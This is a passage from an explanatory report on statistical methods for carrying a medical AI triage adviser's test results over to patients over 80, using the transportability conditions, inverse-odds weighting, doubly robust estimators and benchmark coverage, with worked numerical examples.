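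The likely cause is that the model uses the hospital an image came from as a shortcut to the diagnosis. In one of the datasets, 26% of images show edema (fluid in the lungs), compared with 1.2% in another. Images from different hospitals also look slightly different, so a model trained on both datasets can learn to recognize the hospital, predict "edema" for one and "no edema" for the other, and be right most of the time. It would then tend to miss edema at the hospital where it is rare. In 37 of the 47 cases where performance fell, accuracy rose for patients for whom the shortcut gives the right answer and fell for the others.

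The triage company could run into the same problem. If it added 5,000 messages about people over 80, all from a hotline that nursing-home staff use only in emergencies, the adviser might learn that messages written by nursing staff are urgent. Even after training on many more patients over 80, it might under-triage the ones who write in from home.

Shen, Raji and Chen (2024), in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, studied models that predict deaths in intensive care at 12 American hospitals. Adding a second hospital's patients to the training data changed the AUC by between −0.01 and +0.08. Although the share of Black patients ranged from 1% to 53% across the hospitals, differences in age, sex and race did not significantly predict how much accuracy a model lost when it moved from one hospital to another. A measure based on the full medical records did predict the loss, but weakly, with a correlation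 of −0.30. This suggests that an audit listing only demographics is a poor guide to how well a model will work at a new hospital.

The training procedure can matter as much as the data. Khattak, Patlatzoglou and colleagues (2025), in *Data distribution impacts the performance and generalisability of contrastive learning-based foundation models*, pretrained models on 5.2 million electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) from Brazil, Shanghai and two American hospital systems. In pretraining, the models learned general patterns from unlabeled data by learning to give similar representations to two recordings from one patient and different representations to recordings from different patients. A small classifier then used the representations to predict a patient's sex, which was chosen because every dataset recorded it.

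When the classifier was trained and tested on patients from the same place, the model pretrained on all four datasets did best, with an average AUC of 0.955. Models pretrained on a single dataset scored between 0.924 and 0.942. But when the classifier was trained only on Boston patients, its AUC was 0.598 in Brazil and 0.652 in Shanghai (0.5 is chance), even though the pretraining data included patients from both places.

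The representations had grouped the recordings largely by the machine that made them, which makes sense because differences in equipment make it easy to tell patients apart. Khattak and colleagues then had the model compare patients only with others from the same dataset, which removed the benefit of recognizing the machine. The AUC rose to 0.927 in Brazil and 0.935 in Shanghai. An auditor who looked only at the make-up of the pretraining data would have had no reason to expect such different results.

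### Larger and newer models

Larger models learn more from rare material. Four LLaMA models from 2023, all trained on the same mixture of text, scored 54%, 55%, 66% and 71% on MedLingo, in order of size from 7 to 65 billion parameters. Llama 3.3, a later model with 70 billion parameters, scored 83%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 96%. Both came out in 2024, so the test may well be easy for a 2026 model. In *MERLIN-DDx*, the score on rare codes rose from 0.6 for a model with 0.6 billion parameters to 9.6 for one with 32 billion, while the score on common codes rose by about a quarter, from 31.6 to 40.1.

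The performance gap between rare and common diseases therefore narrows as models get larger, but it had not closed in these open models of 2026. The leading commercial models are much larger, and their developers do not publish their training data. Outsiders can measure how well those models handle rare diseases, but they cannot check whether the errors are related to how often each disease appears in the training data.

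The kind of text also matters. *Didactic knowledge or Clinical Cases?* (2026) compared models trained on equal amounts of textbook-style and clinical text. Clinical text helped with clinical tasks, and it helped with tests of knowledge nearly as much as textbook-style text did. Textbook-style text helped little with clinical tasks. Jia and colleagues saw a similar effect in an older model, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, whose MedLingo score rose from 61% to 84% after other researchers trained it further on text that included hospital notes, some from the same hospital as the test. So a thousand pages about old people's illnesses could help the triage adviser a lot or very little, depending on whether they resemble the messages it will receive.

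### Using an audit to choose what to test

In Jia and colleagues' results, page counts from the training data help to predict which terms a given model will get wrong more often than others. The counts don't give the model's error rate, since the four LLaMA models learned from the same text and their scores differed by 17 points. The results therefore don't fully support the paper's suggestion that people who work with medical text could estimate a model's performance in a specialty from the training data alone. Page counts also can't show that the adviser errs on at most 10% of people aged 80 and over, as the company claims.

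An audit can still help the company choose what to test. The company could search open collections for the ways illness presents differently in old age, and test the adviser on those that rarely appear. If it can inspect the model's internal representations, it could also check how far apart those of older and younger patients are, which would show whether more training cases from older patients are likely to help.

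Suppose the search finds little text on a set of presentations that account for 10% of contacts from people over 80. The company can afford to have doctors label 500 cases, so it draws 250 at random from the contacts with these presentations and 250 from the rest. The adviser is wrong on 50 of the first 250 (20%) and 15 of the second (6%), so its estimated error rate for all patients over 80 is 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 6%, or 7.4%. A simple random sample of 500 would have included only about 50 contacts with these presentations, and the standard error for them would have been 5.7 percentage points instead of 2.5.

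The audit affects only how the company divides its 500 cases. If the audit had flagged the wrong presentations, the company would have learned less about the adviser's weak points, but the estimate for all patients over 80 would still be unbiased.

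## When can test results from one population be carried over to another?

The triage company wants to make a claim about patients aged 80 or over, but only 40 of its 1,000 labelled test cases come from that group. Clinical trials have long had the same problem. A trial measures what a drug did for the people who enrolled, but doctors and insurers want to know what it would do for everyone with the disease. Statisticians first worked out when trial results can be carried over to a wider population, and then applied the answer to prediction models.

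### From an HIV trial to the population with HIV

ACTG 320 was an American trial of a three-drug treatment for HIV. It enrolled 1,156 adults in 1996, about 20% of them women. Researchers randomly assigned 577 to the new combination and 579 to a largely ineffective older one, and followed them for 52 weeks. According to *Transporting randomized trial results to estimate counterfactual survival functions in target populations*, several trials by the same research network had smaller shares of Black and Hispanic women and of patients over 40 than the national population living with HIV.

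Cole and Stuart (2010), in *Generalizing Evidence From Randomized Clinical Trials to Target Populations*, estimated what an HIV treatment trial would have found if its participants had resembled the Americans infected with HIV in 2006. They modeled each person's probability of being in the trial, given their age, sex and race, and gave more weight to participants from groups the trial had under-recruited. In the trial, the hazard ratio was 0.51, which means that patients on the new drug combination developed AIDS or died at about half the rate of the others. After weighting, the ratio was 0.57, so the estimated benefit was somewhat smaller but still large.

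This result depends on Cole and Stuart having measured and correctly modeled every feature that affects both who enrolled and how well the treatment works. Buchanan (2014), in *Causal Inference in HIV/AIDS Research*, explains why both parts matter. A trial with too few women still gives the right answer for the population if the drug works equally well for women and men. To judge whether a result carries over, researchers therefore need to know which features change the treatment's effect, called effect modifiers, as well as how the participants compare with the target population.

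Effect modifiers can be hard to guess. At a workshop described in the Institute of Medicine's *Observational Studies in a Learning Health System* (2013), the cardiologist Robert Califf recalled a worldwide trial that compared ticagrelor, a drug that prevents blood clots, with an older drug. Ticagrelor did better overall and in every predefined subgroup except patients in North America. A later analysis suggested that North Americans' higher aspirin use was the reason. Weighting the results from other continents to match North Americans' age and sex would probably have predicted a benefit that the North American patients did not get.

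### The two conditions

*Extending inferences from a randomized trial to a new target population* (Dahabreh, Robertson and colleagues, 2018) sets out general conditions for carrying over a trial's result. Some are about the trial itself, such as random assignment to a well-defined treatment, and two are about applying the result to the target population.

The first is conditional exchangeability. For a drug, it means people with the same covariates would have the same average outcome under a given treatment, whether they come from the trial or the target population. For the triage adviser, it means patients with the same covariates get equally good advice on average in both populations.

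The second condition is overlap, which means that every kind of patient in the target population could also appear in the source population. In symbols, Pr[S = 1 | X = x] > 0 for all covariate values x that occur in the target, where S = 1 marks the source population.

Nobody can test exchangeability without outcomes from the target population, so the case for it has to rest on medical knowledge. Judging overlap takes medical knowledge too. The company can see which covariates its cases have, but overlap is required only for the covariates that exchangeability depends on.

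Adding covariates makes exchangeability more plausible but overlap harder to satisfy. The company's 1,000 cases probably include several women with heart failure, but they may include no 88-year-old woman with heart failure, dementia and limited English.

ACTG 320 shows how adjusting for only a few characteristics can hide a lack of overlap. The trial admitted only people whose CD4 count, a measure of the immune cells that HIV destroys, was 200 or lower. Many Americans with HIV have higher counts. Weights based on age, sex and race can't reveal this gap, so Cole and Stuart's figure holds for people with higher counts only if the relative benefit of the drugs doesn't depend on the count. *Generalizing trial evidence to target populations in non-nested designs* (2021) later compared the trial's participants only with patients who had a count below 200 and had never taken the modern combination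 therapy. This makes the comparison fairer, but those patients are a much narrower group than the paper's stated target population, the 1.1 million Americans living with HIV.

### From treatment effects to a model's errors

Steingrimsson and colleagues applied the same two conditions to the performance of prediction models. This problem is simpler than the one for trials in one way, because the company can run its adviser on every labelled case and see whether it was wrong. Trial researchers need random assignment because they never see what would have happened to a patient on the other treatment.

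As before, L is the loss, X is the set of covariates, and S = 0 marks the target population. The company wants to know the expected loss in that population, E[L | S = 0]. The derivation has three steps.

First, split the target population into groups with the same covariates. The overall risk is the average of the groups' risks, weighted by their size:

E[L | S = 0] = Σₓ E[L | X = x, S = 0] × Pr(X = x | S = 0)

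The company can estimate the last term, each group's share of the target population, by collecting covariates from a random sample of the people over 80 who use the service. It can't estimate the other term, the average loss in each group, because it has no correct answers for these people.

Second, apply conditional exchangeability, which makes the average loss at each x the same in both populations:

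E[L | X = x, S = 0] = E[L | X = x, S = 1]

Third, substitute the right-hand side into the first equation:

E[L | S = 0] = Σₓ E[L | X = x, S = 1] × Pr(X = x | S = 0)

The company can now estimate everything on the right, using the labelled source cases for the average losses and the target population for the shares. Overlap guarantees that the source population has an average loss for every x in the sum. If some x occurs only in the target population, its term is undefined, and the company can't calculate the sum.

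Suppose the only covariate is whether a patient has three or more long-term illnesses. In testing, the adviser is wrong for 15% of patients with that many illnesses and 5% of the others. If 20% of the tested patients have that many, the overall error rate is 7%. If 60% of the service's users over 80 have that many, their error rate is 0.6 × 15% + 0.4 × 5%, or 11%, which is above the 10% that the company wants to promise. In practice the company would have many covariates and would usually weight individual cases instead of adding up groups.

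Steingrimsson and colleagues assume that patients with the same covariates have the same full distribution of outcomes in both populations. This is stronger than assuming equal average losses, and it makes the result hold for any loss. Equal average outcomes would not guarantee equal average losses. Suppose that 70-year-olds have the same average blood pressure in two cities, but the standard deviation is 10 points in one and 15 in the other. A model that predicts the average perfectly has a mean squared error of 100 in the first city and 225 in the second. For outcomes that either happen or don't, equal averages are enough, because the average determines the whole distribution.

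In their basic setup, the model also sees only the covariates. But the triage adviser reads a whole message, including details not recorded as covariates, such as which symptom comes first and what the writer leaves out. Two patients with the same recorded illnesses might need the same level of care, yet the adviser might misread one of their messages. The company's exchangeability assumption is therefore partly about how people write.

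### Prediction error modifiers

In the example with long-term illnesses, the adviser's error rate differed between populations, although it was the same for patients with the same number of illnesses. The number of illnesses is what Steingrimsson and colleagues call a prediction error modifier, a covariate with which a given model's error rate varies. If the two populations differ in a prediction error modifier, the source population's average error is likely to be wrong for the target population.

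Steingrimsson and colleagues illustrated this with simulated data in which a single feature ran from 0 to 10. People with a value of 0 were about 4.5 times as likely to come from the source as from the target, and the reverse was true at a value of 10. Outcomes were also harder to predict at high values. In 10,000 runs, a model of exactly the right form had an average squared error of 22.5 in the source and 45.8 in the target. The error was higher in the target because more of its people had outcomes that were hard to predict, not because of any conditional shift. Weighting the source cases gave an average estimate of 45.8, the correct figure. They built the data to satisfy both conditions, so the simulation checks the method but doesn't show whether real patients satisfy them.

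Whether a covariate is a prediction error modifier depends on the model and the loss. Age might change how much a patient benefits from a drug without affecting how often a model misjudges the patient, or the reverse. A covariate that mattered for last year's version of the adviser may not matter for this year's. Changing the loss can also change which covariates matter. If the adviser sends old people to the emergency department too often and young people too rarely, its error rate may be the same in both groups, but age will be a modifier under a loss that penalizes under-triage more than over-triage.

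The company can look for modifiers by comparing error rates between groups in its labelled cases. This works only for features that the company recorded and that vary among the patients it tested. If all the tested patients speak English, for example, the comparison can't show whether language is a modifier, however much language matters in the target population.

### Why the training data do not appear in the formula

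The source population in the formula is the population the test cases came from. The derivation and its result don't involve the model's training data, so they would be the same whatever web pages the adviser learned from. Steingrimsson and colleagues don't require the model to be correct, or even to have the right general form. They also allow for a model that someone else built on outside data, in which case all the source and target data can be used for evaluation.

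This helps a company that can't inspect the training data, because it only has to argue that its labelled cases, suitably weighted, represent people over 80.

Test results can still be misleading if the training data included the test cases, because the model may have memorized the answers. Suppose the model would be wrong on 9% of new cases, but a third of the test cases were in its training data and it gets all of those right. The test will show an error rate of 6%. Weighting can't correct this, because the recorded covariates don't distinguish the memorized cases from the others.

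An advice line's private records are less likely than published exam questions to have leaked into web data. But the company can cause a similar problem if its engineers read the adviser's 70 mistakes, rewrite the adviser's instructions to fix them and report the new score on the same 1,000 cases. That score will probably be too good, so the engineers need fresh cases to measure the revised version. The formula also assumes one fixed model, so if the supplier replaces the underlying model, the old losses come from a product the company no longer sells.

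### Where the populations differ

Exchangeability is hard to judge when it is stated as one equation about all the covariates at once. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, break it into smaller assumptions by drawing a selection diagram, which is a causal diagram with arrows from causes to effects and added squares that mark where two populations might differ. A square points to each variable if whatever determines it may work differently in the two populations, so a researcher who leaves out a square is assuming that the variable is determined in the same way in both.

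Their main example is a trial in Los Angeles whose results someone wants to use in New York, where people are older on average. In the diagram, age affects the outcome, and a square points to age. No square points to the outcome, so people of the same age respond to the treatment the same way in both cities. The researcher can then average the effects for each age group in Los Angeles, weighting each group by its share of New York's population, much as in the third step of the derivation above.

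Now suppose that nobody recorded age, but both cities recorded language skills, which vary with age but do not themselves affect the treatment or its outcome. Average language skills differ between the cities. If New Yorkers are just as old as Angelenos but learn the language younger, the square points to language skills. The Los Angeles result then applies to New York unchanged, and weighting it by language skills could only make it less accurate. If New Yorkers really are older, the square points to age, and using the Los Angeles result unchanged may be wrong. The recorded data could be identical in both situations, so choosing the right calculation requires knowing why the cities differ.

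In a small diagram for the triage adviser, age affects which illnesses a patient has and how an illness presents, for instance as confusion instead of fever. Illness and presentation both affect whether the adviser makes an error. The only square points to age, because the target population is older than the source. The age difference can affect errors by two paths, through illness and through presentation. If the company recorded only illnesses, it can adjust for the first path but not the second. If it also recorded age, it can adjust for both, as long as it has test cases at every age.

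The advice line's records may add another square. Suppose nurses wrote the tested messages after talking to patients by telephone, whereas people in the target population type their own. This second square points directly to how the illness is described. Even a perfect adjustment for age and illness leaves that path open, so the company would need messages that patients or relatives typed.

Pearl and Bareinboim also show that if a treatment changes a biological marker that affects the outcome, averaging over the marker as if it were age gives the wrong answer. The company should be similarly careful with anything that happens after the adviser's first reply. For example, the number of messages in a conversation depends partly on the questions the adviser or the nurse asked, so four messages may mean different things in the two sets of records.

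If a square points to every variable, the diagram offers no basis for learning about one population from the other, and researchers would have to start again in the target population. Most real cases fall between that and a diagram with a single square. Drawing the diagram forces the company to write down its assumptions so that a geriatrician can object to them, though it does not show which ones are true. Pearl and Bareinboim complain that researchers prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". Ploddi and colleagues say that researchers rarely use methods of this kind in prediction modeling.

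### When nobody in the group was tested

Suppose the company's 1,000 cases included nobody over 79. If age is one of the covariates, there is no overlap, and the formula is undefined for the target population. The company might drop age and weight the cases by illness instead. Overlap then seems to return, because the source includes people in their sixties with pneumonia, heart failure and most other illnesses of old age. But exchangeability now has to hold given illness alone, so the company has to assume that age makes no further difference once the illness is known.

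That assumption can fail badly. Suppose the adviser is wrong on 8% of messages that describe pneumonia in the usual way, with cough and fever, and on 50% of messages that mention only confusion and tiredness. Nearly all the tested patients with pneumonia described cough and fever, so the error rate measured for pneumonia is about 8%. If 30% of the patients over 80 with pneumonia mention only confusion and tiredness, the error rate for that age group is 0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 8%, or about 21%. Weighting the test results by illness would still give about 8% for pneumonia, and testing another 10,000 younger patients would only make the company more confident in that wrong estimate.

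Recording the main symptom as well as the illness would help, because the source population might include a few younger patients with pneumonia who were mainly confused. The company would then have to assume that age makes no difference among patients with the same illness and main symptom. This is more believable, but it may still be false if, for example, an 85-year-old needs care more urgently than a younger patient with the same illness and symptoms.

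For some products, it is reasonable to assume that test results carry over from one population to another. If a model reads a typed laboratory report and flags the values outside the printed range, the patient's age should make little difference to its error rate. The company has to make this argument for each task, and the argument is much weaker for triage than for reading a printed number.

The assumption is false for pregnancy. A severe headache with blurred vision in a woman who is 34 weeks pregnant may be a sign of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition involving high blood pressure. The right advice for her can differ from the right advice for a woman with the same symptoms who has migraines and isn't pregnant, so exchangeability fails given symptoms alone. Adding the diagnosis to the covariates doesn't help, because pre-eclampsia occurs only during pregnancy and the weeks after birth,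 so overlap fails. Reweighting test results from men and non-pregnant women therefore can't show how well the model works for pregnant women.

The same difficulty arises for speakers of a minority language and patients with a rare disease. English-language test cases may adequately cover the illnesses of people who write in Somali, but they don't test how well the model reads Somali. For patients with a rare disease, the covariate missing from the test cases is the illness itself.

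Dahabreh and colleagues state the general rule for trials. If exchangeability requires all the variables that determined trial eligibility, the target population can include only people who would have been eligible. Researchers can extend the result to ineligible people only if exchangeability holds without the variable that excluded them.

The rule affects many patients. Buchanan cites a review that applied the eligibility criteria of 20 trials from the network behind ACTG 320 to a large group of women with or at risk of HIV. The criteria would have excluded 28% to 68% of them, depending on the trial. At the Institute of Medicine workshop, the statistician Eloise Kaizar said that trials usually include at most half of the target population, and that any conclusion about the rest is an extrapolation. The excluded people may do better or worse than the trial suggests. In one trial, insulin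 pumps controlled diabetes better than injections did, but the researchers had excluded patients who didn't check their blood sugar regularly. Those were the people most likely to benefit from a pump, so the trial probably underestimated the average benefit.

### Well represented, thinly represented and absent

How much the company has to assume about people over 80 depends on how many of them it tested. If 400 of the 1,000 cases came from this age group, the company could estimate the model's error rate from those 400 without assuming that younger patients are similar. It might still have to adjust for other differences, for example if most of these patients lived in nursing homes and the claim is about people who live at home.

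Only 40 cases come from this group. Overlap holds in principle, because it only requires that such patients could appear in the source. But the sample may contain nobody over 90 and only two or three people with dementia, and the formula needs an error rate for each of these subgroups. The company will be tempted to fill the gaps with data from younger patients, which brings back the assumption that age adds little.

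The 40 cases allow a rough check of that assumption. The company can predict the group's error rate from younger patients with the same illnesses and compare it with the rate it observed. If the predicted rate is 11%, the company should expect four or five errors among the 40, and the observed rate would have a standard error of about five percentage points. Ten errors, or 25%, would be strong evidence that age matters beyond illness. Six errors, or 15%, would fit the prediction but also a true rate of 20%. With so few cases, the company could detect a gross failure of exchangeability but couldn't establish that the assumption is sound.

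A group can be missing from a test sample by chance or because a rule excludes it. If one user in 1,000 has a certain rare disease, a random sample of 1,000 users will include no one with the disease about 37% of the time. The company could find such patients by searching more records. But if the advice line sends all pregnant callers to a midwives' service, its records won't include them, however many the company searches. In both cases, without test cases from the group, the company can't measure the model's error rate for those patients or check its prediction.

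If a group is absent from the test data, the company can defend the assumption that the missing feature has no additional effect, collect cases from the group, or narrow its claim to the kinds of patients it tested. Narrowing the claim is cheapest. A claim about adults under 80 could be valid, but a nursing home that bought the adviser would have no evidence about most of its residents.

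## How is a test result reweighted to a target group?

Suppose the company accepts, for the illnesses it has recorded, that the two conditions hold and test results can be carried over to patients aged 80 and over. It still has to turn 1,000 labelled cases, most of them from younger people, into an error rate for the older group. The usual way is to count each case more or less heavily depending on how common such patients are in the target population:

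1. Pool the data. The company puts its 1,000 labelled cases in one table with the covariates of, say, 500 people drawn at random from the over-80s in the service's log. Nobody has to work out the right advice for these 500.
2. Estimate the odds. For each combination of covariates X, the company estimates p(X), the probability that a row of the table comes from the source.
3. Weight the cases. Each labelled case gets the weight (1 − p(X))/p(X). This is the inverse of the odds of belonging to the source, hence the name inverse-odds weights.
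4. Average the losses. The company multiplies each case's loss by its weight, adds up the results and divides by the number of target patients, n₀.

As a formula, with the sum running over the labelled source cases,

estimated risk = (1/n₀) × Σ Lᵢ × (1 − p(Xᵢ))/p(Xᵢ)

In a variation on the earlier example, 800 of the tested patients have at most one long-term illness and 200 have several. The adviser was wrong on 40 of the 800 (5%) and 30 of the 200 (15%). Among the 500 people over 80, 150 (30%) have at most one illness and 350 (70%) have several.

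The table then has 800 source rows and 150 target rows for patients with at most one illness, so each of those source cases gets a weight of 150/800, or 0.1875. For patients with several illnesses, the weight is 350/200, or 1.75. The source cases include 40 errors in the first group and 30 in the second, so the weighted errors add up to 40 × 0.1875 + 30 × 1.75 = 60. The weighted error rate is 60/500, or 12%, compared with 7% unweighted and the 10% maximum the company wants to promise.

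The weights are easier to read if they average 1, which here means doubling them to 0.375 and 3.5. Each weight is then a group's share of the target divided by its share of the source (30%/80% and 70%/20%). Collecting 5,000 target records instead of 500 would multiply every raw weight by ten, but the divisor would also grow tenfold, so the estimate would stay the same. Steingrimsson and colleagues prove this in general, which matters because researchers rarely know what fraction of either population their samples contain.

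The company can estimate p(X) by counting rows when there are only two groups. With twenty covariates, most combinations appear once or never, so it has to fit a model instead. Ploddi and colleagues describe a team that used logistic regression and a random forest for this step.

### What the weights cost in precision

Weighting makes the 200 patients with several illnesses do most of the work. The effective sample size, the number of unweighted cases that would give the same precision, is roughly

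(Σw)²/Σw² = 1,000²/(800 × 0.375² + 200 × 3.5²) ≈ 390

This measure ignores bias, unlike Meng's measure of the same name. The 95% margin of error around the 12% is about 3.5 points, so the data are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 8.5% to 15.5%. That range includes the company's 10% threshold, so the result doesn't establish whether the company meets it. About 98% of the variance comes from the 200 patients with several illnesses, so testing another 10,000 patients with at most one illness would barely narrow the margin.

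Suppose instead that only 20 of the 1,000 tested patients had several illnesses, and that the adviser was wrong on three of them, again 15%. Each of those 20 cases now has a weight of 35. The estimate is still 12%, but the effective sample size falls to about 41 and the margin of error grows to about 11 percentage points. One more error among the 20 would raise the estimate to 15.5%.

Analysts often trim large weights. *Estimating the impact of stimulant use on initiation of buprenorphine*, for example, trimmed weights at the 1st and 99th percentiles when carrying trial results over to people with opioid addiction. That rule would change nothing here, because 2% of the cases share the largest weight. If the company capped the weights at 10, the margin would shrink to about 6 points, but the estimate would fall to 9%. The cap would in effect change the target population to one in which only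 40% of people have several illnesses, and the adviser would then seem to pass. A company that intends to trim should fix the rule before it sees any errors, and report the untrimmed figure as well.

### Predicting the loss instead

The company could also leave the cases unweighted and fit a model h(X) that predicts the adviser's loss from a patient's covariates. It fits this model to the source cases, applies it to every target patient and averages the predictions:

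estimated risk = (1/n₀) × Σ h(Xᵢ), summed over the target patients

In the example, h is 5% for patients with at most one illness and 15% for the rest, and the average over the 500 target patients is again 12%. The methods always agree when there are only two groups, but they can differ when there are many covariates, because weighting relies on a good model of which patients are in the source, while this method relies on a good model of where the adviser makes errors.

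Morrison, Gatsonis and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Estimation of Loss-Based Measures of Model Performance under Covariate Shift*, combine the two:

estimated risk = (1/n₀) × [ Σ h(Xᵢ) over target patients + Σ (Lᵢ − h(Xᵢ)) × (1 − p(Xᵢ))/p(Xᵢ) over source cases ]

The added term uses the weighted source cases to measure the average error in the loss predictions and corrects for it. Suppose the company's loss model wrongly predicts 7% for everyone. The real rate is 2 points lower for patients with at most one illness and 8 points higher for the others. Weighted by the target mix, the average correction is 0.3 × (−2) + 0.7 × 8, or 5 points, which raises the estimate from 7% to 12%. Now suppose the loss model is right but the company weights all cases equally. The source cases' losses match their predictions on average, so the correction is zero and the estimate stays at 12%. If the loss model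 and the weights are both wrong in these ways, the estimate is 7%.

Statisticians call such an estimator doubly robust because it works if either of the two models is right. The company can also fit both models with flexible machine-learning methods and still get valid confidence intervals, provided the models' errors together shrink fast enough as the data grow.

Morrison and colleagues checked this in 1,000 simulated datasets of 1,000 people each. The outcome was yes or no, and they measured error with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual outcome. Estimates from the source cases alone understated the target error by 12%. The doubly robust estimate was unbiased when either model had the right form. When both models left out the curved part of the relationship, every method was biased. Using flexible models that could fit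 curves reduced the bias to 1.1%.

They then estimated how well a model of lung cancer risk would perform among all Americans eligible for screening. The labelled data came from 25,825 people in a large screening trial, who were better educated and less diverse than the target population. For the target population, they had covariates for just 189 people from a national health survey, which does not track who develops cancer. The estimated Brier score was 0.052 by weighting and 0.049 by both the loss model and the doubly robust method, all substantially worse than the estimate from the trial data alone. Weighting was the least precise, with a standard error 53% larger than the loss model's and 12% larger than the doubly robust method's.

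Nobody can check those figures against the real outcomes. As a partial test, Morrison and colleagues split the trial into an artificial source and target, so they knew the target's outcomes. All three methods came close to the right answer. But the split guaranteed conditional exchangeability, so it can't test that assumption.

### Weights can change which model looks best

Steingrimsson and colleagues also compared models in their simulation where a single feature made outcomes harder to predict in the target. The true relationship was a curve. They fitted a model of the right form and a straight line, each with and without inverse-odds weights on the training data. The table gives the average squared error over 10,000 runs.

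| Model | Training | True error in target | Unweighted test error | Weighted test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right form | ordinary | 45.8 | 22.5 | 45.8 |
| Right form | weighted | 46.2 | 22.8 | 46.2 |
| Straight line | ordinary | 66.3 | 34.5 | 66.3 |
| Straight line | weighted | 58.0 | 43.6 | 57.9 |

The unweighted test understated the error of every model, by about half for three of the four. It also ranked the two straight-line models in the wrong order: the ordinary one had the lower error on the source cases (34.5 against 43.6) but the higher error in the target group (66.3 against 58.0). A company that chooses between two versions of its adviser by overall score could therefore choose the worse one for people over 80.

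These conditions are close to ideal for weighting, because there was one covariate and the model for the weights had the right form. According to *Semi-supervised Transfer Learning for Evaluation of Model Classification Performance* (2022), reweighted estimates can be poor when that model is poor.

The weights depend on the patients, not on the adviser. If the company changes its language model, it can therefore run the new version on the same cases and apply the same weights to the new losses, unless the new version has prediction error modifiers that the weights leave out.

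### Discrimination and calibration

The AUC is not an average of losses on single cases, since it compares pairs of patients, one who had the outcome and one who did not. Li, Gatsonis and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating the area under the ROC curve when transporting a prediction model*, developed weighting, modeling and doubly robust versions for the target population's AUC. In the weighting version, each pair counts in proportion to the product of its two weights:

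AUC in target ≈ Σ wᵢwⱼ × [1 if h(Xᵢ) > h(Xⱼ), otherwise 0] / Σ wᵢwⱼ

where i runs over source patients with the outcome, j over those without it, and h(X) is once more the prediction model's output. With the weights from the triage example, a pair of patients who both have several illnesses counts 12.25, and a pair who both have at most one counts 0.14. A few heavily weighted patients can therefore dominate an AUC even more than they dominate an error rate.

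The modeling version first uses the source data to estimate each target patient's chance of having the outcome. It then weights each pair of target patients by the probability that the first has the outcome and the second does not. *Interpretable meta-analysis of model or marker performance* (2024) gives similar estimators for sensitivity, the share of patients with the outcome whom a test classifies correctly, and specificity, the share of patients without the outcome whom it classifies correctly.

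Hospitals can use the same idea when they have the right answer for only some of their own patients. *Personalized antibiograms for machine learning driven antibiotic selection* describes models that help doctors choose antibiotics. Some admissions had no labels, so the researchers weighted the labelled ones to represent all admissions when estimating the AUC. The target group included the labelled admissions, so each weight was 1/p instead of (1 − p)/p.

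For calibration, the company would group source patients by the risk the model gave them and compute the weighted frequency of the outcome in each group. Suppose a model gave 100 source patients a risk of 20%. The outcome occurred in 12 of the 80 patients with at most one illness and 8 of the 20 with several. The unweighted frequency is therefore 20%, which matches the predicted risk. With weights of 0.375 for patients with at most one illness and 3.5 for those with several, the frequency is (12 × 0.375 + 8 × 3.5)/100, or 32.5%. The model understates the risk for the target population by more than a third because it doesn't fully account for the number of illnesses. A model that used the number of illnesses correctly would be calibrated in both populations. The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination, so a reweighted Brier score can't be used to determine which of the two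 has got worse.

### What to weight on when the input is a message

The company behind a heart-attack model could start from the model's short list of features when choosing covariates. The triage adviser has no such list, because its input is whatever somebody types. The covariates that matter are the prediction error modifiers, meaning variables that the model's error varies with, whose distribution differs between the two populations. They include the patient's age, illnesses and medicines, as well as the message's language, author and length, and whether it names the main symptom.

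The company can't reweight on every patient feature at once. If 15 of the 200 tested patients with several illnesses had a relative typing for them, any weight that depends on both features is based on those 15 cases. A sensible approach is to ask geriatricians which few features are most likely to affect the advice, and reweight on those.

Somebody also has to record these features in the same way for both populations. Reading them off the messages is risky, since people leave things out. Suppose only half of the patients with several illnesses mention them, in both populations. The company would then label 100 of its source cases as "several illnesses", with 15 errors, and the other 900 as "at most one", with 55 errors, or 6.1%. It would find several illnesses in 35% of the target messages. The reweighted error rate would be 0.35 × 15% + 0.65 × 6.1%, or 9.2%, when the true rate is 12%.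 The adviser would wrongly seem to meet the 10% threshold, even though the company labelled both sets by the same rule. A link to patients' medical records, or a short form before the conversation starts, would avoid this.

### What the broad tests record about patients

A buyer might ask for scores on a well-known public test instead of the company's own 1,000 cases. The best known is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. According to *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical tests, HealthBench has 5,000 conversations that 262 doctors from 60 countries helped to score, using 48,562 conversation-specific criteria. The formulas above could use such scores by taking the loss on a case to be the share of points the model missed.

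HealthBench is difficult to reweight because it does not record covariates such as each patient's age or illnesses. It sorts its conversations by theme, such as emergency referrals or global health, and its criteria by type, such as accuracy or completeness. *ClinConsensus* (2026) notes that the conversations are largely model-generated, so there is often no real patient whose covariates could be looked up.

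In *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation*, Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues (2026) tagged the questions in HealthBench and five other public tests on 16 features, including the patient's age group. They used GPT-5.2 to tag about 16,000 questions and fixed rules to tag the rest, which came from fitness-tracker cases. Of 18,707 questions from consumers, only 861, or 4.6%, concerned someone over 65. In the United States, people aged 65 and over visit doctors' offices more than three times as often as those aged 18 to 44. The six tests together probably contain too few patients over 80 for any method to give a precise estimate for that group.

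The tags seem fairly good. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 agreed on 90% of them for HealthBench, and two doctors found 97% of the tags reasonable in a sample of 80 questions. But a tag can be a reasonable reading of a message and still not match the patient's real age. The tests' "adult" category, at 89%, can include any 85-year-old who did not give her age, which is the same problem that turned 12% into 9.2% above.

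OpenAI chose the 1,000 conversations in HealthBench Hard, a subset of HealthBench, for their difficulty, and the leading models of the time scored below 32% on them. Weights can correct for a sample with too few old people, but they can't correct for choosing cases because models failed on them, since the recorded covariates don't explain the failures.

Newer tests differ in what they record. HealthBench Professional, released in April 2026, has 525 tasks based on clinicians' conversations with chatbots. OpenMFM's teaching slides, *HealthBench Professional* (2026), describe tasks organized by clinical use, which helps a doctor judge whether a model can write a referral letter but not how well it works for patients over 80. *PatientAgentBench* (2026) gives each case a full patient profile, with demographics, medicines and a pharmacy. A language model wrote the profiles, so a developer could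 generate as many 88-year-olds as it needed. Exchangeability would then mean that the adviser does as well with an invented 88-year-old as with a real one with the same illnesses. That could easily be false if a model describes the invented patient's symptoms more clearly and completely than a real patient would.

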